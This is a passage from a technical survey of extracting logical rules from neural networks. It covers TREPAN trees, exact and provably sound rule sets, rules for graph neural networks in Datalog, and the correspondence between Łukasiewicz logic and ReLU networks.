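| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 size | TREPAN size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
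| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The trees that imitated a network were smaller and more accurate than the trees learned from the data, although individual questions in a TREPAN tree can be more complicated. The method works for any other classifier that can be queried.

TREPAN's weak point is its choice of queries. It models each feature separately, so it can generate combinations that never occur in reality and devote part of the tree to them. *NeuroRule* (2026), which evolves rule sets to explain a network, reports a related problem with synthetic data. Rules evolved only from such data were less accurate than rules evolved from real samples, presumably because part of the search went into regions where the network itself is inaccurate.

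### The smallest exact rule set

If a network has only a few binary inputs, one can run it on every combination of input values and write a rule for each combination that switches the output on. These rules are exact but highly repetitive. In *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler asked when there is a single best way to shorten them.

If switching an input on never switches an output off, the rules need no negation, and exactly one rule set matches the network without redundant rules or conditions. This set is also the smallest. You can find it by going through the sets of inputs from smallest to largest and adding a rule only if no earlier rule covers the case. For the unit A, with "not E" treated as an input, this produces the four rules above.

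To prove this, suppose that two irredundant rule sets match the same network, and take any rule from the first set. When only that rule's conditions are true, the output is on, so the second set must have a rule that uses only conditions from that rule. By the same argument, the first set must have a rule that uses only conditions from this second rule. If either step dropped a condition, the third rule would be shorter than the original and make it redundant. All three rules must therefore be the same.

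When rules can contain negation, a function can have several smallest rule sets. For example, adding either y ← ¬a ∧ b or y ← b ∧ c to the rules y ← ¬a ∧ ¬c and y ← a ∧ c gives the same function, and no smaller rule set computes it. Lehmann and colleagues left open how hard it is to find a smallest set in general. Their faster method, which always adds the rule that covers the most remaining cases, could return five or six rules for the same function, depending on how it broke ties.

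The size of a rule set also depends on the language of the rules. In one standard test problem, the answer is yes when exactly two of six attributes have their first value. Lehmann and colleagues needed 104 rules for this, partly because of how they encoded the attributes. Towell and Shavlik could state it in one rule, which requires that at least two of the six conditions hold but not three or more.

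Querying a network on every possible input takes time exponential in the number of input variables. Twenty binary variables have about a million combinations, and there are about 2 × 10³⁴ possible DNA sequences of the length used in the promoter task.

### Rules that come with a proof

*Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 2001) reduced the number of queries by putting the inputs in a partial order. In unit A, for example, once "not E" replaces E, making another condition true can only raise the weighted sum. If the unit is on for one input, it must also be on for every input that makes the same conditions true along with others, so those inputs need not be tested.

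D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay proved that the rules extracted from what they call regular networks are both sound and complete. Other networks still contain regular subnetworks, so the method extracts rules from each of these and combines them. The combined rules remain sound, but an earlier version of the work (1998) states that completeness has to be dropped.

Thrun's validity interval analysis also proves rules sound, and it works for continuous inputs and for units that are neither fully on nor fully off. To prove that all inputs within certain ranges belong to a class, it starts from the assumption that some input in those ranges does not. It gives every unit an interval of possible activations, restricting the inputs to the rule's ranges and the output to values that would contradict the rule. It then works forwards and backwards through the layers, using linear programming to remove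 values that the other intervals rule out. Linear programming is a standard way to find the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. If any unit has no possible values left, the rule holds for every input in its ranges.

Suppose that unit A's inputs B and C are at least 0.9, E is at most 0.1, and D can be anything from 0 to 1. The weighted sum is then at least 1.8 + 1.8 − 0.2 = 3.4, so A cannot be off.

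A rule may be true even if the analysis fails to prove it, because the method handles each layer of weights separately and can produce intervals wider than the true ranges.

Thrun tested the method on a network that modelled a robot arm with five joints. The rules had to tell which joint positions were safe and which would drive the arm into the table. Each rule started from a single position, and the program widened its ranges for as long as it could still prove the rule. One of the resulting rules used only two joint angles and covered 17.1% of all positions. But coverage grew slowly:

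| Number of rules | Share of positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The rules became more and more specific near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Each rule covers a box and the boundary is curved, so no finite number of rules can cover everything.

### Why there is no fast general method

Some of these difficulties are inherent in the problem. Wurm proved that checking M-of-N rules is just as hard as the rule checking for ReLU networks described earlier. It is also just as hard in networks of step units whose weights and biases are all −1, 0 or 1. Deciding whether a set of rules contradicts itself is at least as hard. Even for a single unit, no known method can quickly decide in every case whether two inputs are interchangeable, the property that M-of-N rules rely on.

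Wurm also proved that, regardless of computing power, a finite set of if-then rules can determine a ReLU network's exact numerical output for every input only if the network computes a constant function. A rule such as "if x is between 0 and 0.1, the output is between 0 and 0.1" allows many different functions within those ranges. Adding rules makes the ranges smaller but always leaves room for another function.

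This applies only to numerical outputs. If the network only chooses a class, a finite set of rules can describe its choices exactly, because the inputs assigned to each class form finitely many regions with flat sides. Describing numerical outputs exactly requires formulas that represent functions, such as those of Łukasiewicz logic.

### Fidelity and size in recent work

Studies from 2026 find diminishing returns like those in the robot-arm experiment in much larger networks. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from language models fine-tuned for tasks such as detecting spam, toxic comments or sarcasm. The rules use yes-or-no variables named after words. For example, the variable "worse" is on when that word is among the strongest readings of the model's internal state, even if the text does not contain it. Each rule adds up the weights of the variables that are on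 and compares the total with a threshold.

Across six tasks with two possible answers, a rule with one variable agreed with the model on 76.7% of test examples on average. Two variables raised this to 81.1% and sixteen to 88.8%. Finding the smallest set of variables that reaches a given level of agreement is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Gao and colleagues therefore ranked the variables by how differently they behaved in the two classes and took the top ones. With two variables, the agreement was within one percentage point of that of the best possible pair.

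Each variable in these rules is read from the network's internal state, so the rules are less simple than they look. To run them without the original model, Gao and colleagues had to train a second network, with 33 million parameters, to predict the variables from the text.

The rules were again worst at explaining mistakes. On 281 examples that the models got wrong, the rules gave the same wrong answer 66.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. When the researchers refitted the weights to the correct answers instead of the models' answers, the rules still gave the same wrong answer 63.7% of the time. Much of the agreement may therefore come from examples that would mislead any rule of this kind, rather than from the rules capturing how the models err.

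Adding rules can also extend a rule set to more cases without making it more accurate. *Bern2Edge* (2026) shows this for networks trained on Adult, a standard census dataset. Its compact rule sets applied to 77.6–89.5% of test examples and were right on 85.9–87.2% of those. Its larger ones applied to 89.9–95.8%, with a slightly lower accuracy of 84.5–86.3%.

A larger rule set is not necessarily more faithful to the network than a smaller one produced by a different method. For a network that classifies the nodes of a graph, *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) reports 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, while a competing method reached 78.6% with 318.

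*NeuroRule* presents its results as a challenge to the common view that models must lose accuracy to become explainable. But rules can be accurate without being faithful to the network. In *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), one network was right on 96.3% of examples and its extracted rules on 94%. From these two figures alone, the rules and the network could disagree on anywhere from 2.3% to 9.7% of the examples.

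## What changes when rules contain variables?

For a building with fifty rooms, a designer can write out "if there is smoke in a room, the alarm in that room sounds" as fifty propositional rules and encode them as before. Logicians call replacing variables with particular objects grounding. The resulting ground rules consist of ground atoms such as "there is smoke in room 7".

Grounding fails when a program describes infinitely many objects, such as all whole numbers, because the program then has more atoms than any network has units. It can also fail when a finite set of objects changes. For example, a network with one unit for each room in a building won't work in a building with different rooms. For infinite programs, theorists have encoded the truth values of all atoms in one real number. For changing sets of objects, researchers use graph neural networks, which apply the same weights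 to every object.

### Infinitely many atoms in one number

A single function symbol is enough to create infinitely many objects. If s(X) stands for "the number after X", then 0 leads to s(0), s(s(0)) and so on. Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler (2007), in *Connectionist Model Generation*, use this program as an example, where e means "even" and o means "odd":

- e(0)
- e(s(X)) ← o(X)
- o(X) ← ¬e(X)

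An interpretation can be written as a number with one digit after the point for each atom, 1 if the atom is true and 0 if it is false. The digits follow the order e(0), o(0), e(1), o(1), e(2), o(2) and so on, where e(1) is short for e(s(0)). The base must be larger than 2 because in base 2, 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number, so two different interpretations would share a code. In base 4, the intended model of the program has the code 0.10011001…, which is 13/51.

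T_P, which applies all the rules once, becomes a function from numbers to numbers. The table shows what happens when all atoms start out false.

| Applications of T_P | Code in base 4 | Correct digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000… | 0 |
| 1 | 0.110101… | 1 |
| 2 | 0.101111… | 2 |
| 3 | 0.100010… | 3 |
| 4 | 0.100100… | 4 |
| 5 | 0.100111… | 5 |
| Intended model | 0.100110… | all |

Each application gets one more digit right, because every atom in this program depends only on atoms that come before it in the list.

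### Why T_P has to be continuous

Hitzler and colleagues use Funahashi's 1989 theorem to show that a network can approximate such a function. Funahashi proved that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of real numbers, and any error ε above zero, some network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units stays within ε of the function everywhere on the set. The codes form a closed and bounded set, so the theorem applies whenever T_P is continuous.

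Two interpretations have close codes if they agree on a long stretch at the start of the list of atoms. T_P is continuous if sufficiently close codes always lead to close results. Hitzler and colleagues prove that T_P is continuous exactly when, in any interpretation, the truth values of finitely many atoms determine whether the rules derive a given atom.

The one-rule program p ← q(X) fails this condition. It derives p if q is true of at least one object. Suppose the objects are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the atoms are listed in the order p, q(0), q(1), q(2), …. Consider the interpretation in which only q(0) is true, then the one in which only q(1) is true, then only q(2), and so on. Their base-4 codes are 1/16, 1/64, 1/256 and so on, which approach 0, the code of the empty interpretation, where every atom is false. The rule derives p from each interpretation in the sequence, so the result always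 has the code 1/4. It derives nothing from the empty interpretation, so the result there has the code 0.

The function therefore jumps at 0. A network of sigmoid units is continuous, so its outputs at 0 and just beside 0 are almost equal. The correct results differ by 1/4, so the network's worst error is at least 1/8, however many hidden units it has. The logical reason is that checking finitely many atoms cannot establish that p is false, because the next q-atom might be true.

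T_P is continuous if every variable in a rule's body also occurs in its head. Each ground atom is then the head of only finitely many ground rules, so its truth value depends on only finitely many atoms. The program for even and odd numbers meets this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the program p ← q(X) with the added fact p fails it, but T_P is still continuous because p is always true. T_P is continuous exactly when, for each atom it makes false, either no ground rule has that atom as its head or the current truth values of finitely many atoms block all such rules.

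The safe class excludes many ordinary rules. For example, "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of Z and Z is a parent of Y" has a variable, Z, that occurs only in the body. T_P is still continuous if there are finitely many people, but with infinitely many, this variable makes it discontinuous. Hitzler and colleagues also consider a weaker approximation theorem that covers discontinuous functions but allows large errors on a set of inputs with a small total length. The codes have a total length of zero, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out a network that is wrong on every one of them.

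### From existence to construction

Reasoning usually takes many applications of T_P, and errors can grow each time the network feeds its output back in. Let ε be the largest error the network makes in one application, and let λ be the largest factor by which applying T_P stretches the distance between two codes. After n rounds, the error is at most ε(1 + λ + λ² + … + λⁿ⁻¹). If every atom depends only on earlier atoms, as in the even–odd program, λ is at most 1/2 in base 4, and the error never exceeds 2ε.

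For other safe programs there may be no such λ. Hitzler and colleagues infer one from continuity, but this inference is invalid. Suppose there are two function symbols, f and g, and the list puts p(f(X)) at twice the position of p(X). The rule p(X) ← p(f(X)) is safe, but it makes the atom at position n depend on the atom at position 2n. A change of 4⁻²ⁿ in the input can then change the output by 4⁻ⁿ, which is 4ⁿ times as large, and this factor grows without limit as n increases.

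Funahashi's theorem also guarantees that a network exists but does not give its weights. Bader and colleagues showed how to construct one for programs in which every atom depends only on earlier ones. They keep only the ground rules whose heads are among the first n atoms. This leaves a finite program that gives the same results as the full one for those atoms.

A finite ground program is propositional, so Hölldobler and Kalinke's recipe with one hidden unit per rule could encode it too. At any given precision, a single number can encode the truth values of only finitely many atoms. A 64-bit floating-point number has room for about 26 base-4 digits. Bader and colleagues found the accuracy of the one-number code very limited for this reason, and spread the code over several numbers.

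### Datalog and graph neural networks

Most databases contain finitely many objects and need no function symbols. The difficulty is that a network has to work on databases with objects that were not in its training data.

Datalog is a rule language for such databases. Its rules can contain variables but no function symbols, and the basic version doesn't allow negation. An example is grandparent(x, y) ← parent(x, z) ∧ parent(z, y). To apply a rule, one finds every way of replacing its variables with objects that makes the body true, and adds the resulting heads. Some versions also allow inequalities such as y ≠ z, so a rule can require two different children.

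A graph neural network treats the database as a graph. Objects are nodes, and facts about two objects are edges, with a different type of edge for each relation. Each node starts with a list of zeros and ones that records the facts about that object alone, such as whether a room has smoke. Every layer then computes a new list of numbers for every node v:

new(v) = σ(b + A · old(v) + Σ_c B_c · agg{old(u) : v has an edge of type c to u})

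A and B_c are tables of weights, b is a list of biases and σ is an activation function such as ReLU. The aggregation function, agg, takes the maximum, sum or mean of the neighbours' lists. After the last layer, the network predicts a fact if the corresponding number reaches a threshold.

All nodes share the same weights, so the network, like a rule with variables, can be applied to any number of objects, regardless of their names. In this basic form, the network predicts only facts about single objects. To predict relations, researchers can add a node for each pair of objects that already occur together in some fact.

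### Non-negative weights and exact rules

Datalog without negation is monotonic, meaning that adding facts to a database never removes a conclusion. A graph network with sum or maximum aggregation is also monotonic if the weights in A and B_c are nonnegative and σ is increasing and nonnegative. A new fact either turns a 0 into a 1 or adds an edge. Neither change can lower the sums and maxima, or anything that later layers compute from them.

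Monotonicity makes it easy to check whether a rule is sound. For the rule alarm(x) ← connected(x, y) ∧ smoke(y), it is enough to test the network on two databases. The first consists of connected(a, b) and smoke(b). The second covers the case where x and y are the same object, and consists of connected(a, a) and smoke(a). If the network predicts alarm(a) on both, the rule is sound, because any database in which the rule applies contains a copy of one of the two, and the additional facts can't lower the score. If the network fails to predict alarm(a) on either one, that database is a counterexample.

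*On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) proves that every monotonic network with maximum or sum aggregation and an unbounded activation function such as ReLU has an equivalent Datalog program with inequalities. Applying the program's rules once to any database gives exactly the same facts as the network predicts.

This result can extend to networks that use sums, even though a node can have any number of neighbours and a rule mentions a fixed number of variables. Suppose that a room's alarm sounds when its score reaches 1, and every connected room with smoke adds 0.3. Four such rooms are enough, and a fifth changes nothing. The network is therefore equivalent to a rule that requires four different connected rooms with smoke. In deeper layers a neighbour can contribute many different amounts, but Tena Cucala and colleagues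 proved that there is always a smallest positive one, which limits how many neighbours can matter in each layer.

One finds the program by listing all tree-shaped rules up to a certain size and keeping the sound ones. In a tree-shaped rule, the conditions branch out from x and the branches never meet. Such rules can't detect that three rooms are all connected to each other. They also can't express that one room is reachable from another through any number of doors, because the network has a fixed number of layers and corresponds to applying the rules once.

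Tena Cucala and colleagues describe the procedure as possible in principle and left a practical version to future work.

Networks that use only the maximum can't count neighbours, so their programs need no inequalities. Conversely, every program of tree-shaped rules without inequalities has an equivalent network. That network can be huge, because it has a unit for every tree-shaped formula up to the required size. If there is only one relation and one property, and rules may look at four neighbours and two neighbours of each, the proof's upper bound on the width of a layer is 2²⁴, or almost 17 million units.

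### Accurate networks without a single sound rule

Ordinary training produces both positive and negative weights. To find out how this affects the rules, Morris and colleagues in 2024 trained relational graph convolutional networks (R-GCNs), a popular type of graph network for filling in missing facts. Their networks had two layers, sum aggregation and ReLU.

They built most of their training data from known rules, so that they could check whether the networks had learned them. They started from two existing databases, WN, about relations between English words, and FB, about general knowledge. They then chose rules of a certain form and added the facts that these rules derive. The forms were:

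- hierarchy: S(x, y) ← R(x, y)
- symmetry: R(y, x) ← R(x, y)
- cup: P(x, y) ← R(x, y) ∧ S(y, z) ∧ T(w, x)
- hierarchy with exceptions: T(x, y) ← R(x, y) ∧ ¬S(y, z)

The last form contains negation, and the exception applies when y has an S-link to anything. In the "large hierarchy" data, the rules contributed many more facts, to make the rules as easy as possible to learn. The networks had to predict a random tenth of the facts from the rest and to reject false facts, which the researchers made by replacing the relation in a true fact. The researchers also used three standard benchmarks without inserted rules, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

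They also trained a second version of each network, setting every negative weight to zero after each training step. The table compares accuracy on test data. The last column gives the share of the inserted negation-free rules that were sound for the non-negative version.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative | Inserted rules sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN, hierarchy | 98.9% | 98.8% | 100% |
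| WN, symmetry | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
| WN, large hierarchy | 99.7% | 99.7% | 98% |
| FB, hierarchy | 92.2% | 97.5% | 54% |
| FB, symmetry | 94.0% | 98.1% | 91% |
| FB, large hierarchy | 98.9% | 99.7% | 52% |
| WN, hierarchy, some with exceptions | 89.0% | 66.9% | 52% |
| WN, cup, and hierarchy with exceptions | 83.3% | 62.7% | 50% |
| FB237v1 (benchmark) | 68.4% | 75.0% | – |
| NELLv1 (benchmark) | 60.4% | 91.9% | – |
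| WN18RRv1 (benchmark) | 94.0% | 95.2% | – |

For the ordinary networks, the last column would contain only zeros, since no Datalog rule at all was sound for them.

The proof covers infinitely many rules. Suppose that a network predicts S for an object when its score is at least 1. Property R gives the object a score of 5, but each neighbour of a certain kind lowers the score by 0.01. With 401 such neighbours the score is 0.99, and the network no longer predicts S, although R still holds, so the rule S(x) ← R(x) is unsound. Longer rules fail in the same way, because conditions without negation can't exclude additional neighbours. For any rule body, one can build the smallest database that satisfies it and then add neighbours of this kind until the score falls below 1.

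For each kind of fact, it is therefore enough to find one kind of neighbour whose effect is negative after passing through the layers. Morris and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of node properties and relations for each network. In every ordinary network, they found a combination with a negative effect for every kind of fact.

Removing the negative weights lowered accuracy by about 22 and 21 percentage points on the two datasets with exceptions, and caused almost no loss elsewhere. Accuracy was higher on most negation-free data, probably because the restriction rules out functions that don't fit such data. The gains on the benchmarks are harder to interpret. These networks can only predict relations between objects that already occur together in a fact. Few of the pairs in the validation data did, which left little data for choosing the prediction threshold.

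Morris and colleagues also tried a compromise on some of the datasets. After every pass through the training data, they set just enough of the weights closest to zero to exactly zero to make a chosen share of the kinds of fact monotonic. On the hierarchy data with exceptions, even the mildest setting lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 79.5%, and none of the inserted rules became sound. With more than half of the kinds of fact monotonic, accuracy was 69.6% and 30% of the negation-free inserted rules were sound.

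### Scoring functions and averages

Many systems predict relations without adding nodes for pairs. They compute a list of numbers for each object and use a scoring function to decide whether a relation holds between two objects. One such function, RESCAL, multiplies the first object's list, a table of weights for the relation and the second object's list. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) showed that RESCAL and several other functions become monotonic if their weights can't be negative. Functions based on distance can't become monotonic, because raising one of the numbers can move two objects closer together or further apart.

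A system that combines a monotonic scoring function with a monotonic network using the maximum has an equivalent Datalog program. If the network uses sums instead, the proof covers RESCAL and similar scoring functions. But in the program's rules, the conditions on one object share no variables with the conditions on the other. If a maximum-based system follows the rule grandparent(x, y) ← parent(x, z) ∧ parent(z, y), it must therefore also follow a more general rule that doesn't link x and y through z. The paper's example of such a rule amounts to "anyone with a child is a grandparent of anyone with a parent".

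Averages cause a different problem, because they can fall when neighbours are added, even if all weights are non-negative. If one of a room's two neighbours has smoke, the average is 1/2, and adding two neighbours without smoke lowers it to 1/4. Morris and Horrocks show that a network can use this to predict a property exactly when at least half of an object's neighbours have it. First-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is", can't express this condition, so no program of first-order rules is equivalent to the network.

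They also proved that the sound rules of such networks are very simple. Consider the rule "x is a professor if x advises a graduate student". If this rule is sound, the network must still predict "professor" when x also advises a million people who aren't graduate students. The average is then almost the same as if x advised no graduate students. Because the activation functions are continuous, the network must also predict "professor" in that case. The simpler rule "x is a professor if x advises anyone" is therefore sound too. For a broad class of rules without negation, the conditions on neighbours can be reduced in this way to requiring a neighbour of a certain type.

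The table shows how test accuracy changed in the two studies when the researchers ruled out negative weights. The scoring-function results are for RESCAL with maximum aggregation.

| Data | Scoring function | Mean aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| WN, hierarchy | 92.7% → 88.6% | 99.5% → 99.8% |
| WN, symmetry | 96.1% → 94.3% | 99.4% → 100% |
| FB237v1 | 58.8% → 91.0% | 68.7% → 71.8% |
| NELLv1 | 58.9% → 70.6% | 75.2% → 93.4% |
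| WN18RRv1 | 91.5% → 95.8% | 93.7% → 95.5% |

On data with exceptions, accuracy again fell, from 78.0% to 73.2% for RESCAL and from 86.2% to 71.6% for averages. The jump for RESCAL on FB237v1 is less impressive because the ordinary version had accepted almost everything as true, including most of the false facts, which suggests a badly chosen threshold. On the validation data, the ordinary version was clearly better by a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold.

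### Is the network at fault, or the rule language?

A rule may be unsound for a network because the network hasn't learned it. In the symmetry data, R(a, b) always implies R(b, a). A network that predicts R(b, a) from R(a, b) but withdraws the prediction when enough unrelated facts are added has learned something else, even if it scores 99% on the test.

How serious this is depends on how many facts it takes to make a rule fail. The proof shows that some number of harmful neighbours is enough, but that number may be far larger than in any real database. A rule counts as unsound whether it fails half the time or only for objects with a million neighbours.

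On data with exceptions, rules can instead be unsound because the rule language can't express the exceptions. If T(x, y) holds whenever R(x, y) does, unless y has an S-link, a perfect network must stop predicting T(x, y) when y gains an S-link. No useful rule without negation can be sound for that network. The non-negative networks can't represent the exception, and on the cup data they seem to have learned the rule without it. They found 85% of the true facts, but only 59% of their predictions were correct. The rule language explains only part of the result, because these datasets also contained negation-free rules, and none of those was sound for the ordinary networks either.

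A third possibility is that the soundness test includes inputs that never reach the network. Morris and Horrocks found almost no sound rules on the symmetry data, although their non-negative networks reached 100% accuracy. They conclude that a network that averages over neighbours cannot capture the symmetry rule, because extra neighbours could always dilute the average. In their set-up, however, nodes stand for pairs of objects, and the pair (x, y) has exactly one reversed pair, (y, x), so the average is over a single value and cannot be diluted. A network that copies R from (y, x) to (x, y) therefore follows the symmetry rule on every database, even though the rule fails on graphs that no database produces.

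A sound rule can also be false. In the 2025 experiments with scoring functions, one type of network accepted so many facts on NELLv1 that 970 of the 980 possible rules with one condition were sound, but only 52% of its predictions were correct. Morris and Horrocks found that some of their networks followed the rule "everything is a publication" on a university database. Such rules are still useful because they reveal a fault that wasn't apparent from the networks' 91.5% accuracy.

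### Graded modal logic

For networks with negative weights, the closest match is graded modal logic, whose formulas are true or false at a given node of a graph. They use "and", "or" and "not" to combine properties of the node with conditions of the form "at least n neighbours satisfy φ", where φ is another such formula. For example, a formula can express that a room has at least two neighbours with smoke and that none of its neighbours with smoke has a sprinkler.

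Every formula of this kind has an equivalent graph network with sum aggregation. Let clip(x) be x limited to the range from 0 to 1, and let each part of the formula have a unit whose value is 1 if that part is true at the node and 0 if it is false. The remaining units follow from these:

- "not φ" is 1 − φ.
- "φ and ψ" is clip(φ + ψ − 1).
- "at least n neighbours satisfy φ" is clip(s − n + 1), where s is the sum of φ over all neighbours.

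In the other direction, Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that graded modal logic can express any property that a graph network computes and first-order logic can express. Tena Cucala and colleagues state the result in terms of ALCQ, which is essentially the same logic in a different notation.

A logic with negation can express exceptions, which Datalog without negation can't. But the simple soundness check no longer works, because a small database doesn't represent all the larger ones that contain it when any additional fact might cancel the prediction.

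## Why does Łukasiewicz logic match ReLU networks?

To capture the exact number that a ReLU network outputs, which if-then rules can't do, a logic needs formulas that define the same kind of numerical function that ReLU networks compute. Łukasiewicz logic, which Jan Łukasiewicz and Alfred Tarski described in 1930, has such formulas because its connectives only add, subtract and cut off the result at 0 or 1.

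### The connectives as neurons

The table writes each connective with ReLU.

| Connective | Truth value | With ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| ¬x ("not") | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| x ⊙ y ("and") | max(0, x + y − 1) | ReLU(x + y − 1) |
| x ⊕ y ("or") | min(1, x + y) | 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) |
| x → y ("if x, then y") | min(1, 1 − x + y) | 1 − ReLU(x − y) |

Between 0 and 1, these connectives behave differently from the ordinary ones. In ordinary logic "x or x" means the same as x, but here x ⊕ x is min(1, 2x), so 0.3 becomes 0.6. Repeating a variable therefore multiplies it by a whole number, up to the cap of 1, much as a neuron multiplies an input by a weight. The formula x ⊙ (¬x ⊕ y) gives the smaller of x and y, and (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y gives the larger.

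*Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training* (2025) traces the link with neural networks to McNaughton's theorem, described below, and a theorem by Daniele Mundici. Mundici's theorem shows that any algebra obeying the laws of Łukasiewicz logic is an interval of a larger structure with ordinary, unlimited addition. In this sense, Łukasiewicz logic is addition with the results kept between a minimum and a maximum.

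### Every formula is already a network

To turn a formula into a network, one replaces each connective with its ReLU version. Take (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬y, an example from Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*. The part x ⊕ x is 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x), and ¬y is 1 − y. Joining them with ⊙ means adding them, subtracting 1 and applying ReLU:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − 2x) − y).

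For x = 0.4 and y = 0.3, the formula gives 0.8 ⊙ 0.7 = 0.5, and the network gives 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. In a strictly layered network, a hidden neuron must also carry y to the second layer. It can compute ReLU(y), which equals y because y is never negative.

The same replacement works for any formula and uses only integer weights and biases. Adding layers introduces no error, because these neurons, unlike KBANN's sigmoid units, output the exact truth value.

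### McNaughton's theorem

In 1951 Robert McNaughton determined which functions the formulas of Łukasiewicz logic can express. A function f from [0,1]ⁿ to [0,1] is the truth function of some formula exactly when

- f is continuous, and
- there are finitely many linear functions m₁x₁ + … + mₙxₙ + b, with integers for all the m's and b, such that f equals one of them at every point.

This is much more restrictive than ordinary logic, where every truth table has a formula. The theorem excludes x² because it is curved, a step function because it jumps, and x/2 because its slope is not an integer.

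One direction of the proof is short. A single variable satisfies both conditions, and if f and g satisfy them, so do 1 − f and min(1, f + g). All the other connectives can be built from these two operations, so every formula satisfies the conditions.

The other direction has to produce a formula for any given function. It starts with a single linear function clipped to the range from 0 to 1, again written with clip. The following identity, which Zhang and Bölcskei credit to Mundici and to Alan Rose and J. Barkley Rosser, removes one copy of a variable x:

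clip(g + x) = (clip(g) ⊕ x) ⊙ clip(g + 1).

Here g is the rest of the linear function. One can check the identity at each point by looking at the value of g:

- If g is at least 1, both sides are 1.
- If g is between 0 and 1, then clip(g + 1) is 1 and has no effect. What remains is g ⊕ x, which is clip(g + x).
- If g is between −1 and 0, then clip(g) is 0, so the first part is just x. The second part is 1 + g, and x ⊙ (1 + g) is max(0, x + g).
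- If g is −1 or less, both sides are 0.

The second part is needed for the third case because clipping a negative g to 0 removes the information about how far g was below zero, and clip(g + 1) restores it.

Each use of the identity lowers one weight by 1. If only negative weights are left, replacing clip(g) with ¬clip(1 − g) makes them positive. Eventually only integer constants remain, and these clip to 0 or 1, which can be written as x ⊙ ¬x and x ⊕ ¬x respectively.

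The last step combines the linear pieces. Any continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minimums of its linear pieces. Because f stays between 0 and 1, clipping each piece to that range first does not change the result. Each clipped piece has a formula, and the logic can express minimum and maximum, so f has a formula too. For example, the "tent" function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. It is the minimum of 2x and 2 − 2x, whose clipped versions are x ⊕ x and ¬x ⊕ ¬x.

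### A worked neuron

Consider a neuron that computes clip(2x − y). Removing one x leaves g = x − y, so the identity gives

clip(2x − y) = (clip(x − y) ⊕ x) ⊙ clip(x − y + 1).

Both remaining clips are single connectives. The first, clip(x − y), is x ⊙ ¬y, because x + (1 − y) − 1 = x − y. The second, clip(x − y + 1), is x ⊕ ¬y. The neuron's formula is therefore

((x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ x) ⊙ (x ⊕ ¬y).

| x | y | (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ x | x ⊕ ¬y | Formula | 2x − y |
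|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

In the second row, x − y is −0.2. The first part of the formula leaves this out and gives 0.3, and the second part subtracts the 0.2.

In the last row, the shorter formula (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬y from the earlier example gives 0.7, while the neuron gives 1. The formula cuts 2x = 1.8 down to 1 before subtracting y, whereas the neuron computes 2x − y first and then clips the result.

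### From a whole network to a formula

The proof of McNaughton's theorem starts from a list of linear pieces. Zhang and Bölcskei's algorithm works directly on a ReLU network with integer weights, one neuron at a time.

1. Replace every ReLU with clipped neurons. This is possible because the network's inputs lie between 0 and 1, so no neuron's total can exceed some bound. If the total t is never more than 3, for instance, then ReLU(t) = clip(t) + clip(t − 1) + clip(t − 2). For t = 2.6 this is 1 + 1 + 0.6.
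2. Turn each clipped neuron into a formula with the identity above.
3. Substitute the formulas of each layer into those of the next.

The tent function, for example, is also the output of the network ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(2x − 1). The total 2x can reach 2, so ReLU(2x) becomes clip(2x) + clip(2x − 1). The total 2x − 1 never exceeds 1, so its ReLU becomes a single clip. The network then simplifies to clip(2x) − clip(2x − 1). The two hidden neurons have the formulas x ⊕ x and x ⊙ x, and the output neuron, which subtracts one from the other, has the form u ⊙ ¬v. Substituting gives

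(x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x).

This formula differs from the one built from the two pieces, but both have the same truth function. The next section discusses such equivalent formulas and how long they can get.

Together, the two translations show that ReLU networks with integer weights and biases, and outputs between 0 and 1, compute exactly the truth functions of Łukasiewicz logic. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) compares this to Claude Shannon's use of ordinary logic to analyse and simplify switching circuits.

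### Fractions and real numbers as weights

Training doesn't produce integer weights unless one forces it to. To describe networks with other weights, the logic needs more operations.

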